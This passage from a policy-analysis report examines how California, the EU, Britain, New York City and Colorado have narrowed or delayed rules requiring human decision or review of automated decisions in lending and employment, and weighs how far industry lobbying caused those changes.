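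Mactaggart's doubts are one possible cause other than industry pressure, since he had helped write the privacy law and could interpret it without a trade association's help. McDermott Will & Emery's *CPPA Opens Public Comment Period for Proposed CCPA Regulations* notes that the November 2024 text went ahead over a board member's objection. In April 2025, Mactaggart raised First Amendment concerns about compelled speech and behavioural advertising, which targets people based on their past activity. His objections may have shaped the revisions. But he was one of five members, and he was already voicing doubts when the board let the broad definition go forward in November, so his objections alone cannot explain why the board reversed course five months later.

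The agency may also have been following other regulators. When the CPPA published the May draft, it added Colorado's privacy rules and the California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated systems in employment to the materials it relied on. In April the board had also told the staff to look at Colorado's AI Act for ways to align the risk assessments, according to *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*, a report by the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

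Yet the staff had known about some of these models from the start. Their 2023 slides for the board, the CPPA's *Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, proposed the broadest definition and also cited Colorado's privacy rules and the European Union's limits on automated decisions. The agency did not copy those rules in 2023. Something later made consistency more attractive, and CalChamber had pressed for it in its letter.

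Pressure from politicians is the strongest alternative explanation for the change. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the AI industry, and concludes that the final rules reflect his concerns. According to the law firm Freshfields, state legislators told the agency that regulating artificial intelligence in general would exceed its authority. The agency then removed its references to artificial intelligence and later described its rules as aligned with the efforts of both Newsom and the Legislature.

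These interventions do not rule out industry influence. CalChamber shared Newsom's worry about innovation and the legislators' worry about authority, and trade associations routinely lobby governors and legislators. But shared arguments do not prove that one side supplied them to the other. A governor can worry about his state's largest industry without prompting, and legislators tend to guard their own powers. A researcher would need meeting records, emails or early drafts of the politicians' letters to establish whether the arguments came from industry.

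Mondaq's *California Regulator Releases Updated Draft Regulations, Scales Back Proposed AI Privacy Rules* suggests that the agency may also have been reacting to challenges in other states, though this is a legal commentator's speculation.

Industry was probably one cause of the change in May 2025. The board reversed course soon after many businesses objected, chose the direction they wanted over a broader alternative, and cited their costs as a reason. This evidence does not show that industry pressure was sufficient, or that the governor and legislators would have stayed silent without it. The evidence that industry caused the March 2024 change is much weaker. None of this establishes regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense, which would also require showing that industry moved the rule away from the public interest.

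### What industry asked for and did not get

Many business groups welcomed the May draft. Edwin Lombard, a lobbyist for the California African-American Chamber of Commerce, called it a "step in the right direction", Privacy Daily reported. Other groups kept objecting. In a 30 May letter, which the CPPA published, the California Association of Realtors reaffirmed the concerns it had raised in February.

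The agency's table of replies lists comments by number, so it does not reveal who made each request. Several of the requests would plainly have reduced the burden on businesses, and the agency turned them down. Commenters wanted it to:

- regulate only fully automated systems and drop the words "substantially replace";
- reconsider having any rules on automated decisions while the Legislature and the governor were still developing policy;
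- require reviewers to analyse only "necessary" information, instead of "relevant" information;
- exempt calculators, spreadsheets and similar tools even when they replaced human decision-making;
- exclude day-to-day decisions about contract work;
- exempt agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision, when they automated routine business functions.

These refusals count against the idea that industry dictated the text. An agency that simply obeyed business would have granted the first and third requests, which would have removed much of the protection against nominal review. The refusals are weaker evidence against industry having any influence, because industry had already won its main point, a narrower definition, and lost nothing by asking for an even narrower one.

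In the final round, the agency also turned down commenters who wanted a stronger rule. It refused to extend the rule to every system that assisted a human decision, or even just to those that people relied on heavily, and it refused to guarantee reviewers enough time and resources. It had settled the definition in May, and the only notable change to it after that was the profiling clause.

### What research on public comments suggests

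Tran and colleagues summarise research on whether businesses have disproportionate influence on American federal agencies through public comments. Early studies found little evidence that they did. Later work with more data, including research by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, disproportionately affect final rules. California's experience in 2025 fits that pattern, but one case cannot confirm it.

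The pattern also depends on how researchers measure influence. Some have used computers to compare large numbers of commenters' requests with the final rules, and have found weak associations at best. Such methods could miss California's most important change, because the agency narrowed the definition as business had requested but used its own wording and rejected the legal argument behind the request.

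In a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will survive in court while they keep their freedom to decide. California's 141-page table looks like such a record, and the agency begins most of its replies to requests for changes in the definitions by disagreeing. The table's length is better evidence of legal caution than of whether comments influenced the rule.

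Tran and colleagues' finding that businesses cited less evidence than other groups does not show that businesses had less influence, because a comment can matter for reasons other than its sources. In a survey of 115 former officials of the federal Environmental Protection Agency, which Tran and colleagues cite, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A short letter that proposes a workable sentence, as the comment on profiling did, can therefore be more useful to an official than a long one full of references.

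Public comments are also only the visible part of lobbying. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were asked about American AI policy as a whole, where companies can lobby well before an agency publishes a draft and outside the formal comment period. California's agency first narrowed its rule before formal comments opened, so the comment record would miss any private persuasion at that stage.

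Industry can now point to California's change in other states, whoever caused it. In July 2026 the technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked Colorado to narrow a rule that would cover any output with more than a trivial role in a decision. It cited California's "replace or substantially replace" as a comparable framework with a much higher threshold. A year earlier, California's agency had listed Colorado's privacy rules among the materials supporting its own revised text. Each state can use the other as a reason to change, and so far appeals to consistency have favoured the definition that covers fewer decisions.

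## What has happened to Europe's limits on solely automated decisions?

European law has limited solely automated decisions since the 1990s, so in Europe the groups that resist more automation are defending the legal status quo. By late October 2026 the EU had not changed its main limit, Article 22 of the GDPR, but it was negotiating a proposal to loosen it. Britain had already replaced its version of the article with a more permissive rule. The EU had also postponed a separate requirement that risky AI systems allow human oversight.

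### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still let software decide alone if the decision:

1. is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
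2. has authorisation under an EU or national law that also protects the person's rights;
3. rests on the person's explicit consent.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

Article 22 therefore requires a human to make the decision unless an exception applies, in which case the person affected usually has only a right to appeal to a human. Widening the exceptions makes more people rely on an appeal.

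Because Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, a company can also avoid it by involving a person. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied her score. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan officer's signature therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. The court's test resembles the "key factor" test that California's agency adopted in 2024 and later abandoned.

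### From 1995 to 2016

The EU took the idea of limiting solely automated decisions from a French law of 1978 and adopted it in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. The article covered decisions based on an evaluation of someone's creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work, and it already had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. A company that used the contract exception to turn someone down had to provide safeguards, but the directive's only example was letting the person give her point of view. The GDPR, adopted in 2016, added an exception for consent and an explicit right to human intervention.

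Companies lobbied heavily while the EU was drafting the GDPR. The best-known evidence comes from LobbyPlag, a website that campaigners and data journalists launched in 2013. It matched amendments proposed by members of the European Parliament with papers from lobbyists, including Amazon and the American Chamber of Commerce. Identical wording is strong evidence that a member used a lobbyist's text, but these matches concern the regulation as a whole and don't show that industry shaped Article 22. The drafting process added an exception to the article but also strengthened a safeguard, so the result for industry was mixed.

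### "Necessary" even if a human could decide

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws that it presented as simplification. One amendment rewrote Article 22. The Commission's wording appears in *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft by the Council of the EU, which represents member governments. The table compares that wording with the current law and with a later Council draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

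| | Current GDPR | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | A person has a "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision | A decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if an exception applies | Returns to the "right not to be subject" |
| Contract exception | The decision must be "necessary" for the contract | The same, "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means" | The decision must be "necessary"; the preamble says that a human alternative does not rule out automation |
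| Human intervention on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose Maria, who lives in Vienna, applies for a loan on her bank's website, and software rejects her application within seconds. At the bank's branches, loan officers decide on applications for the same loan.

Under the current wording, the bank will struggle to argue that software alone had to decide on Maria's application, because the branches show that people can decide on such applications. Without her explicit consent or a law authorising the decision, the bank would need an officer to decide.

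Under the Commission's wording, the branches would not count against the bank. The bank would still have to show that the automated decision was necessary in some other sense, perhaps because it promises online customers an immediate answer. If it succeeded, the software could refuse Maria, and the amendment would have replaced her right to a human decision with a right to ask an officer to intervene after the refusal.

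The Commission's concern was reasonable, because a person could make almost any decision given enough time. If that possibility made automation unnecessary, the contract exception would almost never apply. But the amendment would also have let a company ignore a human alternative that was inexpensive and already in use. A narrower clause could have allowed automation only where a human decision was impracticable, much as California's first draft did.

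### Who wanted the change and who opposed it

Meta's *Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) called the Commission's clarification "an important step in the right direction". Estonia's justice ministry registered the paper as an incoming letter on 18 December 2025 and listed Meta as the correspondent, which identifies the sender but does not rule out other authors. The paper came a month after the Commission's proposal, so it cannot have caused it, but Meta may have lobbied earlier.

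Meta also asked for a change that could have mattered more. It wanted a decision to count as having legal effects only if it "decisively determines" someone's legal status, entitlements or contractual rights. Any other decision would count only if it was comparable in significance and had a "prolonged or permanent impact" that might systemically exclude the person, cost her a significant amount of money or keep her from essential services.

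Maria had no contract with the bank when it refused her, and she could apply to another lender the next day. The bank could therefore argue that Meta's version of Article 22 did not cover the refusal. She might answer that losing the loan had significant financial consequences. If the bank won, she would lose the right to human intervention as well as the right to a human decision.

Meta justified this change by accusing regulators of turning a right to challenge decisions into a prohibition "that has never existed in the GDPR". The distinction matters because a prohibition protects Maria even if she never complains. But Barczentewicz (2026), who supports the reform, writes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Court of Justice endorsed a prohibition in principle in the SCHUFA case. The Commission's wording would also have weakened Meta's argument, because if software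 may decide alone "only where" an exception applies, every other solely automated decision is plainly unlawful.

The main published case against the amendment is *Beyond Simplification*, by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups. It objects that the new wording turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two wordings allow exactly the same decisions if read literally, but EDRi is concerned that courts and regulators, who tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, may be more generous with the conditions of a permission.

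EDRi's more substantial objection is to the new test of necessity. It argues that a company could design a service around automation and then cite that design as proof that automation is necessary. Maria's bank could close its branches, dismiss its loan officers and advertise ten-second loans, which only software could deliver. The bank's own business decision would then satisfy the legal test. Bode and Huelss described a similar process in weapons policy.

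EDRi also feared that human intervention would become nominal. The Commission did not propose to weaken that safeguard, but more automated refusals would mean more requests for human review. If 5 per cent of the 400 people the bank refuses each day asked for a review, and each review took fifteen minutes, the bank would need five hours of an officer's time a day. The bank could provide proper review at that rate, so whether review becomes nominal depends on how the bank staffs it and how closely regulators check.

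Finally, EDRi argued that a change to Article 22 needs a full legislative process, including an assessment of its effect on fundamental rights, and does not belong in a simplification package. CalChamber had similarly told California's privacy agency to leave automated decisions to the Legislature. Although EDRi was protecting a limit on automation and CalChamber was resisting one, both were defending existing law and wanted to move the question to a slower procedure. The advantages Bloomfield attributes to defenders of the status quo can therefore help supporters of the human-authority norm once it is law.

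### The Council's changing drafts

The Commission's amendment cannot become law unless the Council and the Parliament both accept it, so each is a veto point. The Council circulated its first compromise on 20 February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to be gone, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 17 March, reported that the Council had dropped them. EDRi took this as a sign that policymakers were listening to campaigners, academics and data-protection authorities.

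The authorities may have mattered more than the campaigners. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on 10 February, ten days before the draft. According to Barczentewicz, member states followed that opinion when they dropped another part of the package, on disguising people's identities in data. The opinion may have influenced them on Article 22 too, but the timing does not prove it.

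Germany soon asked for part of the amendment to return in recital 38, a passage in the law's preamble that explains its purpose. In its comments of 19 March, in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), Germany wanted the recital to clarify that a company may use solely automated processing even if a human could also take the decision. It added that the two data-protection bodies had recommended identical wording in their joint opinion. If so, the regulators accepted more of the Commission's idea than EDRi did, provided that it stayed out of the article itself.

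Under the Commission's recital, companies were to use the least intrusive of several equally effective "automated processing solutions". Germany's version omitted "automated" without explanation. Maria's bank would compare one piece of software with another under the Commission's wording, but under Germany's it might also have to consider its loan officers and use them if they were equally effective and less intrusive.

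The Council's draft of 21 May restored the "right not to be subject" in the article and put the sentence about a human alternative in recital 38. Barczentewicz considered that sentence the Commission's most useful clarification and regretted its placement in a recital, because recitals do not bind as articles do. He conceded that regulators' attitude may matter more than where the words appear.

With the recital, Maria's bank could argue that having branches does not settle whether automation was "necessary" under the article, but it would still have to persuade a court that it was. The May draft also required the European Data Protection Board to write guidelines on the criteria for such decisions, which would give more influence to the regulators Meta had accused of overreach.

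National governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. A summary by SCL, a technology-law society, covers the position's provisions on scientific research, sensitive data and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so it is unclear whether the May wording survived.

The Parliament has not adopted a position. In *Daten-Omnibus*, Cornelißen (2026) expects one in February 2027, citing the German news site netzpolitik.org. On that site, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported on 6 October, in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, that the camps in Parliament were still far apart. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, relying on the privacy group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have leaned towards looser digital rules, centre-left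 members have tried to keep the present ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals.

These positions concern the whole package, so they may not predict the outcome of a vote on Article 22. The 2016 wording applies until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

### Britain's move to a right of appeal

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so its government could change Article 22 without other countries' consent. In 2021 a government taskforce of three Conservative MPs recommended removing the article, and that September ministers consulted the public on removal in *Data: a new direction*. Most respondents who addressed the proposal opposed it. In June 2022 the government decided to rewrite the article instead, but its bill lapsed before the 2024 election. A Labour government then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

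The Act lets companies make significant decisions by software alone on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. Such a decision no longer has to fit one of Article 22's three exceptions unless it uses sensitive data, which remains tightly restricted. In return, companies must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" and lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

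If Maria lived in Leeds, her bank could let the software refuse her without showing that automation was necessary, but she could still ask for a person to review the refusal. Britain therefore kept the right to appeal to a human but gave up most of the requirement that a human decide. Removing Article 22 altogether would have endangered both the right and the requirement.

British ministers led this change, so it is weak evidence of what corporate lobbying can achieve, but companies can cite it as an example elsewhere. When Meta asked the EU to give its AI regulators a duty to promote innovation, it wrote that Britain had already identified the need for one. Barczentewicz likewise praised the British data-protection regulator's new duty to weigh privacy against innovation and competition. As in the American states, the jurisdiction held up as a model was the one with the looser rule.

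### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 approaches human control differently. Article 22 asks whether software may decide alone, while Article 14 of the AI Act asks whether the people overseeing it are able to do so properly. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include software that assesses someone's creditworthiness or ranks job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can, where appropriate:

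- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Another article requires the business using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these duties address several causes of nominal review. Article 14 requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the evidence Green collected gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough to prevent it.

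Article 14 also does not generally require a person to make or check each decision. Maria's bank could comply even if software alone refused her, as long as trained staff monitored the system and could reverse its decisions. The main exception is for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. At least two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

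During the drafting of the Act, companies tried to limit which systems it would cover. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. OpenAI's argument mainly concerned who should bear the duties. If a general-purpose model is not high-risk, those duties fall on the company that turns it into lending software. Google had asked for an open-source exemption, but the exemption does not free high-risk systems from Article 14.

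The wording of Article 14 also became easier to satisfy. The Commission's 2021 draft expected overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, while the final Act expects them to "properly understand" the relevant ones. The change suited developers, but lawmakers had good reason to make it whether or not anyone lobbied them, because nobody fully understands a large neural network.

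### Delay and repeal

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, such as lending and hiring, and a year later to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. In the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, as CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reports.

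The delay had a practical justification. Developers wanted technical standards that would tell them how to comply, and according to Meta, the European standards bodies did not plan to finish these until the last quarter of 2026. The Commission proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that such support was available, with final deadlines in case it never did. Meta objected that nobody could plan around a conditional date. It asked for a single start date of 2 August 2028 for every high-risk system and for a pause in other parts of the Act.

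The EU adopted the AI part on 29 June 2026, according to SCL, and it took effect in July. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to Barczentewicz. Meta got the date it wanted for products, but the Commission had already proposed that date as its final deadline. The deadline for lending and hiring software is eight months earlier than Meta had asked for.

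Because lawmakers delayed Article 14 rather than repealing it, it will apply to lending software in December 2027 unless opponents win another vote. After a repeal, supporters would have had to persuade the Commission to propose the article again and then get it through both the Parliament and the Council. The delay also gives developers a reason to prepare, since software they are designing now may still be on sale when the rule takes effect.

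Even so, the delay can harm applicants. At 400 refusals a day, Maria's bank will refuse about 136,000 applications over the roughly 340 working days of the delay. Article 22 of the GDPR protects those applicants, but the bank's staff may have to review their cases without the tools that Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

The delay may also become permanent for some systems. The AI Act generally exempts a private company's high-risk system that is already in use when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The Commission proposed moving this cut-off along with the start date. A lending system launched in November 2027 could then stay exempt from Article 14 unless its design changed significantly, while an identical system launched in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. A developer that expects compliance to be expensive therefore has a reason to launch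 early.

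## What became of US laws on AI in hiring, firing and other major decisions?

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 22, so supporters of human decision-making have had to seek laws from cities and states. New York City passed a law in 2021, Colorado in 2024 and California in 2026. All three survive in some form, but officials postponed or narrowed each one.

### New York City's Local Law 144

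Local Law 144 applies to software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer may refuse, so candidates have no right under the law to a human decision.

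The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined this phrase in its final rules of April 2023. Software meets the definition only if the employer:

- relies on its output alone;
- gives its output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses its output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

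Suppose an employer judges Maria on a software score, an interview and her experience. If the score counts for 40 per cent, the interview for 35 and her experience for 25, the law applies because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If the employer changes the weights to 35, 35 and 30, the law no longer applies, although the software still has a large effect on her chances.

Neither side liked the result. BSA, a software trade association, argued that independent audits were not feasible because the auditing profession was too new. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told the *New York Times* in 2023 that the law could have been a landmark but had lost its effectiveness. The department twice postponed enforcement, from January to July 2023, while it revised the rules.

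For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because an employer that considers its software outside the law's definition has nothing to publish, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning. The paper calls this "null compliance".

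The city also had trouble checking compliance. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. As with California's privacy rule, an employer that wrongly exempts itself may run little risk.

### Colorado's right to appeal

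Colorado's SB 24-205 went much further. It regulated AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, medical care and other important services, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. Developers had to document their systems' risks, and businesses using them had to assess the systems' impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

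A person who received an adverse decision could appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal would harm the person, for example because a delay would endanger her life.

AI companies and Governor Jared Polis soon complained that Colorado's law went too far, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI Act*. Legislators postponed its start from 1 February 2026 to that June. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged the law in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which contains a different set of protections and takes effect on 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original law was first due to start.

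The replacement dropped the duties to assess a system's impact and maintain a risk-management programme, but it kept the appeal and made the human's role more specific. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), a person who receives an adverse outcome may seek "meaningful human review" by a trained individual with actual authority to override the system. Developers must give businesses instructions for the review. The business must also explain the decision and the software's part in it within 30 days, so a loan applicant like Maria would know there was something to challenge.

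National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the right applies only "in certain circumstances" and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, in some cases after giving the business 60 days to correct a violation. The law also excludes software that merely summarises or organises information for a person to review. If a bank's software summarised Maria's file and left out her explanation for a missed payment, the loan officer might refuse her without knowing she had given one, and the bank could argue that the law did not apply.

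Observers disagree about how much Colorado weakened its AI law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. The lawyers writing on Mondaq reply that the new law is far from gutting the old one, because it covers more financial and healthcare businesses and because companies will need good internal controls to explain their decisions. Both views can be right, since businesses may keep testing their software voluntarily, but failing to assess its impact will no longer in itself break Colorado's law.

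Industry pressure is one of several plausible causes of the rewrite. The Mondaq article also lists the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws, Europe's decision to delay its AI Act and a bipartisan committee whose report recommended the changes. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Colorado laws, invited more interested groups to negotiate over the second. He told CBS News that his first law was "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The remark may reflect a change of mind or a graceful retreat.

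### California's "No Robo Bosses" bill

Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, wrote California's SB 7, and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. The version that reached the governor in September 2025, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), would have banned employers from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or *deactivate* a worker. Deactivating a worker means cutting off their access to an app that supplies their work, as a ride-hailing company might do to a driver.

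If an employer relied *primarily* on software for such a decision, a human reviewer would have had to examine the output and any other relevant information, such as personnel files or a supervisor's evaluation. Beyond human review, the bill would have required employers to tell workers about software used in almost any decision that affected them, tell job applicants about software used in hiring, and keep a list of all such systems. It would also have barred employers from using customer ratings as the main input for software that made employment decisions.

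Legislators had already removed an important protection, workers' right to appeal. *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, a summary by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, notes that earlier versions of the bill included it. CalChamber's estimate of 715,000 hours of staff time was based on that right, so removing it addressed CalChamber's objection, but this does not show that the estimate persuaded anyone.

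The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 17 and the Senate 28 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. His message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), gave two main reasons. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to businesses using even the most innocuous tools. He also thought the restrictions on software were too broad, citing the rule on customer ratings, which he said could help employers reward good workers.

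Neither reason concerned the requirement for human review. Newsom agreed that unregulated software could harm workers and asked for legislation aimed at specific misuses. The veto defeated the requirement along with the rest of the bill but left room for a narrower version. It would also have been hard to override, because that takes two-thirds of each chamber (27 senators and 54 Assembly members), and SB 7 had received only 45 votes in the Assembly.

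### The firing law of 2026

McNerney tried again on 2 February 2026, introducing SB 947. The new bill left out the notices before use, the duty to notify applicants and the rule on customer ratings. The Assembly approved it 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10 (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, 2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

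The table compares the version of SB 7 that Newsom vetoed with the final text of SB 947. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) contains that text and the bill's earlier drafts.

| Clause | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions needing a human | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
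| Relying *solely* on software | Banned | Banned |
| Relying *primarily* on software | A human reviews the output and other relevant information, "if any" | A human must "corroborate" the decision, using the software's own data or other information |
| If the human finds the output wrong | No specific rule | The employer may not use the output for the decision |
| Notice before use | To workers and job applicants | None |
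| Notice after the decision | Yes | Yes, including that a human corroborated it |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of the last 12 months' data | A description of the data |
| Customer ratings | Not the only or main input | No limit |
| Enforcement | The Labor Commissioner *must* enforce the law | The Labor Commissioner *may* enforce it; the employer has to prove compliance in some cases |

Almost every difference between SB 7 and SB 947 favours employers, but two favour workers. SB 7 would have required a reviewer to look at the evidence without specifying what happened if the reviewer disagreed with the software. Under SB 947, an employer cannot base a dismissal on an output that the reviewer has found inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Also, once someone has shown that software made the decision, the employer must show that it complied or that it did not primarily rely on the software.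 That clause has a drafting flaw, because it leaves out dismissal and refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the final law no longer covers deactivation.

### Did opponents narrow the firing law?

SB 7 already contained both "solely" and "primarily" when it reached Newsom, and SB 947 uses the terms in the same way, so the ban on relying "solely" on AI was not a weaker substitute for a ban on relying "primarily" on it. Summaries may have caused the confusion. When SB 7 passed, *CA Legislature OKs McNerney’s No Robo Bosses Act*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described the bill as barring employers from relying primarily on AI to dismiss workers "without human oversight". That fairly describes the requirement for human review, but it does not mean that an employer could never rely primarily on AI.

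The word "primarily" did narrow SB 947. The bill originally required a notice whenever software *assisted* a decision to discipline or dismiss a worker. Legislators limited the notice to decisions in which the employer *primarily relied* on software. If a manager dismissed Maria mostly because of complaints from colleagues but also consulted her productivity score, the first version would have entitled her to a notice, but the final law does not. The law does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* expects this gap to lead to litigation.

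Other amendments weakened the bill more. Legislators had removed a limit on using workers' personal data to set individual pay, and by mid-June they had also removed workers' right to sue. The version that the Assembly's privacy committee considered on 23 June still protected contractors, covered deactivation and banned software that predicted workers' behaviour for use in employment decisions. It also required an "independent investigation" before an employer could dismiss someone primarily because of software. Legislators removed all of these provisions before the final vote.

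The loss of the independent investigation requirement matters most for the human-authority norm. Suppose Maria works in a warehouse, and software recommends dismissing her because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes on each of three days. The real cause was a failing scanner battery. A reviewer who had to investigate independently would probably ask Maria or her supervisor what happened. Under the final law, the reviewer may use the same data the software used. The reviewer could open the scanner's log, see the same three gaps and treat the recommendation as confirmed.

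Maria could argue that repeating the software's evidence does not corroborate it, since "corroborate" ordinarily implies further support. But the law expressly allows the reviewer to use the same data, so her employer would have a strong reply. The review may therefore catch errors in how the software interpreted its data but miss errors in the data itself.

CalChamber led a coalition of dozens of business groups, including the technology trade association TechNet, in opposing SB 947. Uber and Lyft also registered opposition. The coalition told the committee that the bill would raise costs, expose small employers to expensive litigation and discourage tools that might reduce bias. It accepted the concern about workers dismissed "solely based on automated tools", but argued that the bill was not tailored to that problem.

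The coalition also complained that SB 947 undid many of legislators' amendments to SB 7. SB 7, as vetoed, contained neither the independent investigation nor the ban on predicting behaviour. Legislators removed both after the coalition complained. Removing contractors and deactivation also matched the interests of Uber and Lyft, whose drivers are mostly contractors.

That is good circumstantial evidence that opposition narrowed the law, but not proof, because bill texts do not show who requested an amendment. The League of California Cities, several counties and associations of school administrators joined business in opposing the bill, which applied to public employers. Newsom's veto also gave McNerney a reason to compromise even if nobody lobbied him, and the committee attributed the omission of the rule on customer ratings directly to the veto message.

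Not every amendment helped employers. At the June hearing, McNerney agreed to narrow an exemption for federal contractors to certain aircraft, defence and national-security work. The coalition also failed to stop the bill. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) records that Newsom signed it and still lists the association as opposed through a coalition.

The same negotiations affected a wider California bill, AB 1018, which would have regulated automated decisions in many fields and given people rights to correct and appeal them. Legislators put it aside in 2025. OCBC's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), written for businesses, reports that the bill's author returned in August 2026 with amendments that substantially narrowed it.

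### One federal law against many state laws

Opponents who lose in a state legislature can turn to Congress, which can pre-empt the laws of all fifty states at once, including laws already in force. Pre-emption also gives opponents the advantage of veto points, because a state law's supporters then need a new federal law or a court victory to restore it, even if every legislator in the state agrees with them.

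Much depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. It can set a *ceiling*, which states may not exceed, a *floor*, which lets them require more, or a *moratorium*, which stops states from regulating without creating any federal rule. Suppose Congress required lenders only to tell applicants about their software. Maria would lose any right under Colorado law to have a human review the lender's refusal if the requirement were a ceiling, but she would keep that right if it were a floor. A moratorium might leave her with neither the notice nor the review.

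In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most laws on AI and automated decision systems for ten years. This moratorium threatened Local Law 144 and Colorado's act as well as rules on developers. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband programme, though it did not itself repeal any state laws. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports.

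Colorado rewrote its law while the Justice Department's case was pending, so the administration got much of what it wanted without proving its legal argument. But Colorado's legislators had other reasons to act and had postponed the law before Trump signed his order, so federal pressure at most added to a retreat that had already begun.

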